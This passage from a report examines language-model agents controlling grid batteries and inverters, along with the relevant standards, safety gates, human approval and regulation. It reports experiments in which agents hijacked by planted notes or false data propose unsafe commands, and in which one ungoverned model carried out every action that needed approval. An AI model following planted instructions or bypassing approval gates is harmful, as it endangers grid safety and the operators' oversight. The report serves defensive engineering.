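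Each company's safety gate might approve these actions, because it checks whether local voltage will stay within limits, and 50 MW spread over many feeders may cause no local problem. Only the grid operator can see that ten companies have together moved 500 MW. A limit on how fast each aggregator can change its total output would reduce the risk without requiring anyone to predict which mistake the agents will share.

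Agents work over minutes, which would give operators more time than they had in Virginia or Spain. To use that time, operators need to know which suppliers the aggregators share. Suppose ten aggregators control 50 MW each, and each of five battery vendors supplies two of them. The failure of one vendor's cloud affects 100 MW. If eight of the aggregators use the same model provider, its failure affects 400 MW. An operator can do this calculation only if aggregators disclose their model provider as well as their equipment. In its alert, NERC already tells planners to do something similar for data centres by finding the faults that would take many of them off the grid together.

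### Do different models make different mistakes?

One way to reduce a shared risk is to have a second model check the first. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong in a fraction p of cases and the errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong in

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

of cases. Suppose each model gets 5% of requests wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 2.6%, or one in 38. The second model then removes about half of the errors instead of 95% of them.

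No published study appears to have measured this correlation for language models on grid tasks. The earlier evidence is only suggestive. Five of the six models that Jin and colleagues tested named the same dangerous lines, but they could all have been right or all wrong. The forecaster copies in Bahi and Masrur's simulation tended to make the same mistakes, but they were not language models, and models with different training data might share fewer mistakes.

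Changing the model also can't correct an error that lies elsewhere. With Xia's optional checker, Haiku, Sonnet and a simple script caused almost the same number of violations, mostly because the records listed the wrong phases. Switching among them would have made almost no difference until someone corrected the records.

An operator could measure how correlated two models' errors are in its own work by giving both the same past requests, with known outcomes, and counting how often both are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. The test should include rare conditions, such as conflicting measurements or an ambiguous notice, because models that do well on routine requests may still fail together on unusual ones.

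### Don't central updates also repair faults?

Shared systems can also make flaws faster to fix, which is a serious argument against avoiding them. A vendor that can reach all its inverters can correct a flaw in days, while an owner who has to arrange a visit may never do so. In Australia, manufacturers removed outdated settings from their menus, which probably did more to raise the share of correctly configured solar systems than inspections could. In Spain, by contrast, grid operators could neither see nor control most rooftop inverters, so unsuitable settings could remain unnoticed for years.

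More variety also has drawbacks. An aggregator with five vendors has five sets of software to test and patch, and a small vendor may respond to a new flaw more slowly than a large one. Splitting a fleet among careless suppliers could reduce the size of the largest failure but make failures more frequent.

A vendor can keep much of the benefit of central updates by sending them out in stages. It might first update 1% of the 100,000 batteries, which puts 5 MW at risk, then 10%, and the rest a few days later. This leaves a security flaw open for longer on the remaining batteries, so an urgent patch may justify a faster schedule. Before a company lets an agent act using a new model, it could run that model alongside the old one on the same requests, and keep the old version ready. It can only do this if the provider doesn't replace the old version without notice. Engineering standards set out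 how to approve and record such changes.

Staged rollouts work best for faults that appear quickly. The data centres' counting rule would have passed almost any trial, because it did nothing until three dips occurred within a minute. Once that happened, the effect depended more on how many sites had the rule than on how carefully it had been introduced. Even if every update goes smoothly, an operator therefore needs to simulate rare disturbances and limit how much power one vendor or model can shift.

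### How failures spread to telecoms and water

The Iberian blackout also spread to mobile phone networks. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, found that many users in Spain lost service within 30 minutes, as small sites with little or no backup power went down. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had no service. Larger sites probably had batteries for four to six hours, so the outage then grew more slowly until a last group of users lost service late in the evening.

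Backup power made a large difference in Portugal, where the operator MEO had extensive battery reserves. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* reports that, six to eight hours after the power failed, MEO's customers were half as likely to have lost service as those of NOS and a sixth as likely as those of DIGI.

Communication failures in turn delayed the return of power. According to POWER Magazine's summary, voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators but kept working at the transmission operators. The expert panel recommends that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of backup for voice calls and measurements, independent of public networks.

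Water systems depend on electricity for pumping and treatment, and many power stations need treated water to make steam. In the Polish attack, the smaller heat and power plant could not generate electricity partly because it had lost water treatment. A power failure that stops a waterworks could therefore make it harder to restart a power station, unless the station has its own water supply or enough stored water.

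An agent in the cloud would depend on several of these systems at once. Its data centre may keep running on backup power, as those in Virginia did, while the batteries it controls lose contact with it because a phone mast near them has run out of power. This could happen hours into a blackout, when operators are reconnecting the grid piece by piece. The panel warns that a restored area can collapse again if local grids with a lot of solar reconnect without coordination. Inverters and batteries therefore need a local rule for when to reconnect, with staggered start times, and it must work without the agent.

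## What do engineering standards ask of automated control?

Engineering standards require solar inverters to follow local safety rules, control systems to restrict who can send commands, and protective equipment to work even when the main controller fails. A company can apply most of these rules to a language model agent without knowing how the model works. The standards help much less in judging the agent itself, because nobody can specify how a language model should respond to everything it might read.

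Four families of standards matter most for DERs. One comes from IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional association, and three from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Standard | Subject | Current edition | Does it address AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1547 | How DERs behave on the grid | 2018, with a cybersecurity guide (1547.3) from 2023 | No |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Varies by part; the system requirements date from 2013 | Not specifically |
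| IEC 62351 | Security of grid communications | Varies by part, from 2007 to 2026 | Not specifically, but its access rules cover software |
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety | 2010, with a new edition due in early 2027 | The 2010 edition discourages it; the new one covers some kinds |

### What must an inverter do without instructions?

IEEE 1547 contains the kind of local reconnection rule that a grid needs after a blackout, and an inverter can follow it without an agent or a working internet connection. With the default settings, the inverter waits until the voltage has stayed between 0.917 and 1.05 pu and the frequency between 59.5 and 60.1 Hz for five minutes. It can then start to export, raising its output gradually over another five minutes. Small sites can start after a random delay instead of raising their output gradually.

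The standard also requires inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances, and to disconnect within two seconds if their part of the grid is cut off from the rest. Grid companies can adjust many of the settings within fixed ranges. An agent with permission to do the same could weaken the local protection that is supposed to limit its mistakes. It is safer to let the agent propose export limits but not change the protection or reconnection settings.

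Local rules can create a common-cause failure. The first edition, from 2003, required small generators to disconnect when the frequency fell to 59.3 hertz. Frequency falls when there is too little generation, so a large number of generators disconnecting under this rule would have made the shortage worse. The 2018 edition allows them to operate between 56.5 and 62 hertz.

IEEE 1547 leaves most cybersecurity to the grid company and the owner. Each distributed energy resource must support at least one of three communication protocols, one of which, Modbus, has no built-in way to confirm who sent a command. The 2023 guide, IEEE 1547.3, recommends measures such as access control, separate networks and plans for recovering from an attack. Following the guide is optional, so an inverter can meet IEEE 1547 and still accept a false command.

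### Which equipment should an agent be able to reach?

Under IEC 62443, a company divides its control system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar risks, and conduits, which are the communication paths between zones. Each zone and conduit gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on how capable an attacker it has to withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills.

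For the noon request, the agent and the documents it reads could form one zone, the safety gate and its data a second, and the equipment that sends limits to the inverters a third. The agent's zone would have a conduit to the gate but none to the inverters. If an attacker took control of the agent through a planted note, the agent could send bad proposals to the gate but not commands to the inverters.

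The standard groups its technical requirements under seven headings, all of which an operator can apply to an agent.

| Requirement | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | The agent has its own account and never borrows an operator's |
| Use control | It can propose export limits but can't change protection settings |
| System integrity | Nobody can change its model, instructions or tools without approval |
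| Data confidentiality | It can read only the records it needs for the current request |
| Restricted data flow | It can contact the gate but not the inverters |
| Timely response to events | A separate system keeps its logs and raises an alarm about unusual activity |
| Resource availability | The feeder keeps working if the agent or its provider fails |

A zone can have a different level for each requirement. In one IEC example, a zone needs only level 1 for confidentiality but level 3 for authentication. That may suit a controller that holds few secrets, but an agent with the records of many sites would need a higher confidentiality level.

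Old equipment often can't meet a requirement directly, so the standard also accepts a compensating measure. The same approach suits a language model, because the operator can't eliminate its vulnerability to planted instructions but can put a gate between the model and the equipment.

Agents are hard to assign to zones for two reasons. First, they often run in a provider's cloud, where a zone can't have a physical boundary. A specification from IEC (2025) extends the series to internet-connected industrial equipment and calls for virtual as well as physical zones. Second, agents can change roles, as Belliardi (2026) points out in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*. Belliardi is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation but was giving his own views. If an agent starts the day summarising alarms and later gains a tool for changing limits,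 its original risk assessment no longer covers everything it can do. The operator should therefore repeat the assessment whenever an agent gains a tool.

The system requirements in IEC (2013) are still current, and Belliardi lists a second edition as in progress. The International Society of Automation, which helps write the series, has published a position paper recommending it as a framework for industrial AI (ISA, 2025).

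### What does a signed command prove?

IEC 62351 protects the messages that control centres, substations and DERs exchange. According to IEC, it covers the main grid protocols as well as access roles, cryptographic keys and security logs. One technique it uses is the digital signature, in which the sender's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message and the receiver's software checks the code with a matching public key. If someone changes an export limit from 2 kW to 5 kW in transit, the check fails.

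The check still succeeds, however, if the agent chose 5 kW by mistake or if the data were false at the source. The solar vendor's cloud in Xia's main experiment, for example, could have signed its false readings with its genuine key. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the limit is safe.

Signatures are more useful when each agent has its own key. The logs then show which agent sent a command, and the operator can cancel one agent's key without stopping the others.

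Part 8 of the series covers access. Its new edition, IEC (2026), assigns roles to "human users, automated systems, and software applications", and lets each one access only what its role requires. The previous edition, IEC (2020), used the same wording. An agent is a software application, so an operator can give it a role that allows it to propose releases but not approve them. However, roles don't change with conditions on the feeder. An agent with permission to raise export limits keeps it whether the voltage is 1.03 pu or 1.05 pu, so something else has to check the voltage.

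### How reliable must a protective function be?

IEC 61508 applies where a malfunction could injure people or damage the environment, and companies can also use it to protect expensive equipment. For example, an agent might adjust the output of a boiler that heats nearby homes, while a separate device shuts off the burner if the pressure gets too high. The company gives that device a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how much it relies on the device.

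For a device that rarely has to act, each level sets a maximum probability that it will fail when needed. The last column of the table shows how many tests in a row the device would have to pass to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it meets this limit. This number is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where p is the maximum probability of failure.

| Level | Maximum probability of failure | Tests without a failure |
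|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

Passing the tests would not be enough to earn the level, because the standard also covers how engineers design, check and change the device. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies. If a provider replaces the agent's model, earlier results may no longer apply, and the test count starts again.

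The pressure cut-off should also have its own sensor and valve, so that one fault can't disable both it and the normal controls. Engineers often estimate what fraction of failures has a shared cause. Even if that fraction is only a tenth, two devices that each fail 1% of the time will both fail about 0.1% + (0.9%)² = 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. An agent and a gate that use the same state estimate would not count as separate in this sense.

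According to IEC, part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on how independent the people who assess a safety function must be, and part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The 2010 edition does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) explains that AI can make it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. The entry in the standard covers AI that corrects faults and predates language model agents. A company can still use the technique if it justifies the choice. The same paper reports that IEC 60880, the software standard for nuclear power plants, excludes AI from functions that need a high level of safety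 integrity. This would keep a language model out of a reactor's shutdown system, but not necessarily out of an advisory role in the control room.

The new edition replaces this general discouragement with three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety methods. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified an adequate set for class III. BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I, and it covers class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft covers only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model would probably fall into class III today, so the new edition is unlikely to offer a way to certify an agent as a safety function.

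### Why is a language model hard to specify?

Under the default settings of IEEE 1547, an inverter must stop exporting within 0.16 seconds if the voltage reaches 1.2 pu. An engineer can test the inverter just below and just above that threshold and be fairly sure how it will behave at other voltages. A language model has no comparable threshold to test around, because a small change in wording can alter its answer and the number of possible inputs is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens.

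ISO and IEC published a technical report on this problem, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When engineers train a model on examples, they may have no complete specification to test it against. The examples may leave out rare but critical conditions. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour can also drift from what they tested.

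Belliardi adds that an incident involving an agent may be impossible to reproduce, and that repairing the agent may mean retraining the model rather than patching one component. Standards for tests, communication between agents, audit logs and human oversight are still missing. He considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent and less developed than functional safety standards.

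IEC is preparing a series on industrial agents, IEC 63718, but Belliardi's list shows only the first part, on fundamentals, in progress. According to the proposal in BSI's *Agents in industrial automation*, that part will explain what agents are and help readers decide whether to use them, so companies will need another source for detailed safety requirements.

Researchers are working on the missing tests. Xia mentions that the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents in OT environments. Engineers can use a testbed to see what an agent does with industrial tools, and to find failures, before the agent can affect a real plant. For the reasons above, though, this testing can't show that no failures remain.

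Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech leads the DerGuard project and a laboratory that studies the security of computer-controlled physical systems. One of the laboratory's recent projects aims to detect attacks in near real time by combining AI with knowledge of how power systems operate. Another looked for security weaknesses in solar inverters and similar devices. Zonouz wants a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker takes it over.

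### How can a simple monitor overrule an agent?

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A much simpler monitor checks each action before it takes effect. It blocks any action that could lead to danger, and a simple backup controller takes over if necessary. Engineers then need to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the complex controller.

The monitor has to account for what will happen before its next check. Suppose a 10 kWh battery must keep 4 kWh in reserve for a nearby phone mast. It now holds 5 kWh, and an agent proposes discharging it at 8 kW for the next 15 minutes. The battery is above its reserve now, but the discharge would use 2 kWh and leave only 3 kWh. The monitor therefore blocks the discharge or limits it to 4 kW, which would use exactly the spare 1 kWh. The backup controller only has to stop the discharge.

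This works regardless of why the agent proposed 8 kW, whether it misread a price, followed a planted note or made an arithmetic mistake. But the monitor needs an accurate reading of how much energy the battery holds. If the meter reads 1 kWh too high, the true level is 4 kWh, and even the 4 kW discharge will use up part of the reserve. Xia notes that runtime assurance usually assumes the monitor has access to the true state of the system.

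Rafy applied the method to a transmission grid in TwinGridShield, which handles each command as follows:

1. The agent chooses from a short list of actions: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some customers' demand, or do nothing.
2. Software checks that the equipment exists and that the numbers are within the permitted range.
3. A grid twin calculates the power flows that would result.
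4. The software releases the command only if the grid would stay connected and the flows, generator outputs and cuts in demand would stay within their limits.
5. Otherwise it does nothing and sends a person, or a separately certified controller, a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a grid model with 14 buses connected by 20 lines and transformers. A program stood in for an agent under attack and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. Checking only the format of the commands stopped none of them. A filter for suspicious wording let 210 through because half of the simulated attack types did not contain the words it looked for. TwinGridShield let none through and took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, although a real grid would need a longer calculation.

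That perfect score was close to guaranteed, because Rafy used the same grid model as the gate to decide which commands were unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, the score shows only that the software follows its own rules. In a more useful experiment, Rafy gave the gate incorrect information. The table shows the share of unsafe commands the gate then approved.

| Error in the gate's information | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
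|---|---|---|---|
| Demand at each bus is randomly higher or lower than measured, by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line can carry this much less than recorded | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm than errors in the line ratings because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the recorded line ratings were all too high. If the records give a line's limit as 100 megawatts but the true limit is 80, the gate will approve a command that puts 90 megawatts on the line. A 20% margin would prevent this, but it has the same drawback as a wider voltage margin.

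TwinGridShield could not evaluate the noon request because its simplified power-flow calculation leaves out voltage. An operator would need a digital twin that models voltage, and preferably a gate that also reads independent meters. Rafy did not test sequences of commands that are safe individually but dangerous together.

The fallback of doing nothing is safe if the grid is within its limits, but if a line is already overloaded, blocking a bad remedy leaves the overload in place, and someone or something else must act. On a feeder, the local rules in IEEE 1547 provide part of that backup, since inverters can respond to high voltage and disconnect if it rises too high.

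### Can the software make an agent wait for approval?

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant around a model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model can choose from nine tools, and software outside the model enforces four rules:

- Only tools on the approved list can run.
- The agent can take only a limited number of steps.
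- Certain actions need the operator's approval.
- Every number in the results must come directly from a tool or from the inputs to it.

When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, the software sends a token to the operator's screen. The token works once, only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, so the agent can't use approval for one action to carry out another. It expires after five minutes by default.

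The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with planted text and false claims of authority. The one model tested without the rules carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. Enforcing the rules added only 12 to 16 milliseconds to a response that typically took about two seconds.

The approved actions in this experiment could not harm the grid because they only started forecasts or simulated the loss of a line. A program acted as the operator and approved the agent's proposals. The experiment therefore shows that software can make an agent wait for approval, but not that a person would make the right decision.

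Some of the agent's mistakes would have been easy for a person to miss. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, it proposed simulating the loss of one line when the operator had asked for two. In 11 of 310 runs on routine questions, it used the wrong data series, date, hour or number of records, so it gave real figures but answered a slightly different question. The software displays the source and time of each figure, so a careful operator could notice such errors, and Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators do.

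### What are the limits of human approval?

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can act. In Spain, for example, staff could not connect the remaining shunt reactors before the blackout. Requiring human approval would only delay protection against such events.

Export limits allow more time for checking, but there may be too many to check. Suppose a control room receives 120 requests an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would keep four people busy full time. If a gate settles 90% of the requests automatically, the remaining 12 take 24 minutes. Those 12 will tend to be the difficult ones, with conflicting data or voltages close to the limit, so two minutes each may be too little. An operator who falls behind has a strong incentive to approve requests without checking them.

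People also come to rely on systems that usually work. At 14:14 on the day of the 2003 North American blackout, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed. Control-room staff did not realise this for more than an hour. Because they saw no alarms, they believed their grid was in order and discounted phone calls that suggested otherwise.

Too much information can be as harmful as too little. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Operators also believed a valve had closed because of an indicator light, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor was losing cooling water. An approval screen for an agent could mislead in the same way if it shows that the inverters received new limits but not how the voltage then changed.

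An agent that is nearly always right may be particularly hard to supervise. In the Greek experiment, about one in 28 routine answers used the wrong source, time or quantity. An operator who has just checked 27 correct answers may not look closely at the next one. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. A company can measure this by adding known mistakes to simulator exercises and counting how many its staff catch.

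IEC 61508 gives little guidance on using human approval as a safeguard. The draft of the new edition allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover human factors in detail. A company that relies on human approval to prevent an accident therefore needs its own evidence that the approval works.

To make approval more useful, the screen should show the exact change, the expected voltage, and a reading that the agent did not supply. If nobody answers in time, the request should lapse and the existing safe limits should stay in force. The gate should repeat its check just before the command goes out, because solar output may have risen in the five minutes since the operator looked. Staff who practice running the feeder without the agent are also better prepared for what to do after they reject its proposal.

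## What do regulators require when AI controls infrastructure?

In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. That advice is voluntary. Most binding rules predate language model agents, and whether they apply to a company depends on its size, the voltage of its connections or what its software does. An EU law regulates AI in critical infrastructure directly, but its main requirements don't apply until December 2027. A company whose agent controls 200 MW of home batteries could therefore have detailed security duties in the EU and none under North America's mandatory grid security standards.

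### What did the seven countries advise?

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced the guidance on 3 December. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led its development, with partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

The sentence about safety decisions refers to physical safety, meaning the prevention of injury and damage. The agencies give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because a language model can invent a plausible answer. Using a model to summarise a boiler's maintenance records would be consistent with the advice, but letting it decide whether the boiler must shut down would not.

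The guidance has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how it fails, check its output against other sensors and keep the skills to run the equipment without it.
2. **Consider whether the job needs AI.** An operator should first ask whether an established tool would do. If it buys an AI product, it should control what the vendor does with its data and be able to switch the AI features off.
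3. **Establish governance.** The operator should assign responsibility for the system, and test it away from live equipment before using it.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** People remain responsible for safety, and the equipment must keep working if the AI fails.

The agencies also describe where industrial sites usually use AI, using a common model that numbers the layers of equipment from 0 to 5.

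| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that detect unusual readings or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Predictive models that warn of faults |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
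| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse data or improve workflows |

The table places language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data copied from the control system. It describes common practice and does not forbid other arrangements. It fits a factory better than a fleet of home batteries, because an aggregator's agent may run in an ordinary business cloud, at level 4 or 5, and send commands over the internet to controllers at level 1, with little in between.

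CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the control system sends data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access in return. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. If AI does change control settings, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement. An agent that recommends a battery schedule can follow this advice easily, but one that resets the batteries every five minutes needs automatic limits and a way to alert a person when it reaches them.

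The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch. It should also record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from that of any person or other machine, and plan for the AI's failure as it would for a cyberattack.

Nobody enforces any of this. The agencies note that most international technical standards for AI suit office IT better than control systems, and that AI may not be able to meet the safety certifications some equipment needs.

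### What do NERC's mandatory standards cover?

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the main binding security rules for the North American grid. In the US, the energy regulator FERC approves them, and companies that break them can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day. The strictest requirements apply to systems with a high or medium potential impact on the grid, and low-impact systems have fewer requirements.

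For the more important systems, remote users have to log in through an intermediate computer, with encryption and more than one proof of identity. The company must be able to see a vendor's remote sessions and cut them off. It must also check people's backgrounds and give them security training before they get access. An agent can't undergo a background check or security training, so the company has to decide whose authorisation it is acting under.

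The standards also control changes to systems. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that a company must keep a baseline record of each system's operating system, applications, open ports, patches and custom software. The company must authorise any change from that baseline and, where it can, verify the source of new software and check that nobody has altered it.

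This works less well for a language model that someone else hosts. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, the consultant Keirsten Brager points out that a provider can update a model and change its behaviour while the product's name and everything in the baseline stay the same. Xia's models released different amounts of solar power, so such an update could matter to the grid. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, Brager suggests that a company reopen its approval of an AI tool whenever the tool gets a new model version, wider permissions or another data source, or when someone removes a step requiring human approval of its actions.

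Companies must also manage the risks from suppliers, and they can't pass their legal responsibility on to them. FERC describes a company that hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date. The contractor didn't, which left unnecessary connections open, and the company had no procedure to catch this in time. The same principle would make a company responsible for an agent it rents from an AI provider.

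#### Do the standards mention AI?

Regulators have no requirements for AI that controls infrastructure. In a February 2026 Energy Central post, *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich explains that NERC drafted almost all of its standards before generative AI became important, so they neither permit nor prohibit it.

The standards can still make using a language model agent impractical, because they were written for computers on a company's own premises and an agent usually runs in a provider's cloud. FERC staff found that companies using cloud services for certain security functions could not show that they complied. The cloud provider hides details a company needs for its baseline, is unlikely to let it test for vulnerabilities, and employs people whose backgrounds the company can't check. The staff advised companies to keep high- and medium-impact systems free of cloud components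 for now. NERC is working on new requirements for the cloud. Until those are in place, a utility that wanted an agent inside such a system would probably have to run the model on its own computers.

An agent that only gives advice may fall outside the standards, which apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. Alrich argues that a language model advising an authorised operator has no such effect, because the operator decides what to do. He thinks AI should only advise and never control the bulk grid, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure of having repaired it. For the same reason, he argues that NERC should not rewrite its access rules to treat agents like vetted employees.

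The law distinguishes clearly between advice and control, but the distinction is less clear in a control room. FirstEnergy's alarm software did not control any equipment in 2003, yet its failure left staff unaware that their grid was in trouble. Operators who come to depend on an agent's advice could similarly miss a problem if the agent fails.

#### What has NERC done since 2024?

NERC's early interest in AI was mostly in its benefits. In April 2024, it sent the US Department of Energy the *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which listed voltage control, state estimation and restoring power among AI's possible uses. NERC also suggested that AI could adjust protection settings, which people now change by hand. It called the list preliminary and had compiled it from public information, including some that AI had generated.

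In November 2024 NERC followed this with a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, a discussion document that imposed no duties. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities in the US, the paper linked the interest in AI to the growing complexity of the grid.

No reliability standard for AI appears to have followed. Instead, FERC's staff have begun to apply the existing rules. In their audit report of 13 October 2026, they wrote that AI tools are increasingly common in networks covered by the CIP standards, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Companies generally had the tools under control but managed the tools' access in different ways. The staff linked access management to the requirements for granting and removing access to systems and sensitive information. Their examples were all general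 assistants (ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot), so the audits are evidence that AI has reached these networks but not that it is operating the grid.

### Why do most aggregators fall outside NERC's rules?

NERC's legal authority covers the bulk power system but not local distribution, where most DERs connect. NERC's definition generally begins at 100 kilovolts, and a solar or battery plant usually comes under it if its units total more than 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW) at a common connection point. Forty thousand home batteries of 5 kW each have a combined capacity of 200 MW, but they would generally fall outside the definition because each connects separately at household voltage.

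When a company already operates larger plants, the standard adds its DERs to the generation total used to classify its control centre. The centre counts as medium-impact when that total reaches 1,500 MW in one interconnection, a region whose grids are synchronised. FERC staff found that some companies had left DERs out of the total. In some cases, a company operated more than 500 DERs with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes.

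Suppose a company runs 1,400 MW of large plants from one control room. If it also operates the 40,000 batteries from that room, the total rises to 1,600 MW and the stricter requirements apply, including those that are hard to meet in the cloud. An independent aggregator that operated only those batteries would have no duties under the CIP standards.

Control can also be aggregated across companies. Ampyx Cyber reports two arrangements from the 2026 audits in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled generation for several registered operators from one centre. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems as low-impact. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC will focus its 2027 compliance checks on security risks including "aggregation of control".

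Other recent rules leave the same gap:

- In March 2026 FERC approved stronger protection for low-impact systems, according to the Federal Register (2026). The new standard includes better checks on remote users, but it still covers only systems that belong to the bulk grid.
- An executive order of August 2026 deals with foreign-made grid equipment, including its software. Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* says that it starts at 69 kilovolts, far above the voltage of a home battery.
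- The reliability standards that NERC is preparing for data centres would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

A 50 MW data centre could thus soon have mandatory duties, while an aggregator that can switch four times as much power has none under these standards. The aggregator would still have to follow wholesale market rules, its contracts with distribution companies, and state law. States can also ask about AI directly. New York has ordered 12 utilities to list every use of AI, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, but the order does not specify what an agent may control.

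### When does EU law treat AI as high-risk?

The high-risk systems listed in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Most of the uncertainty is about the term "safety component". The Act's definition includes components that perform a safety function and components whose failure would endanger people or property. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act is narrower, describing systems that directly protect infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

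An AI system that forecasts demand for a heating company would therefore normally fall outside, while one that detects dangerous pressure in the pipes and closes a valve would normally fall inside. An agent that decides when batteries should charge is harder to classify. If it only looks for the cheapest hours, and separate equipment keeps the voltage safe, the company can argue that the agent has no safety function. That argument is weaker if a wrong command could damage equipment before anything else stopped it.

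A safety gate that uses AI to block dangerous commands could be high-risk under the Act even where the agent it supervises is not, because the gate has an obvious safety function. Building the gate from ordinary software that only follows rules written by engineers would generally keep it outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which is another reason to build it that way.

AI on the high-risk list is also exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The developer must document why the exemption applies. Systems that profile individuals do not qualify, and an agent might do this if it predicts when each household will be at home.

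#### What must a high-risk system do?

The developer of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and assess whether the system complies. For infrastructure, the developer can make that assessment without an outside body. A company that builds an agent on someone else's language model and puts it into service under its own name would normally count as both the agent's developer and its user.

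The EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These requirements don't mean that a person must approve every action. An agent that sets 40,000 batteries every five minutes makes about 11.5 million settings a day, so oversight would have to mean that staff set the limits, watch the total and step in when something looks wrong.

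A stop button that switches off all the batteries may not meet the requirement for a safe stop. If the batteries are supplying 200 MW in the evening, pressing it would remove that power from the grid at once. A safer design would stop the agent from issuing new commands and let the batteries reduce their output gradually under a local rule.

To be robust, the system has to withstand errors and inconsistencies that come from its surroundings or from its contact with people and other systems. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against attempts to corrupt the training data or to feed the model inputs designed to cause a mistake, which would be relevant to false solar data and planted notes. The Act does not set a threshold for robustness, so a company could not tell from the text alone whether an agent that approved 3 of 87 unsafe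 requests was robust enough.

#### When do these requirements apply?

The original date was 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 as part of the digital omnibus package moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already subject to EU safety law, such as gas boilers.

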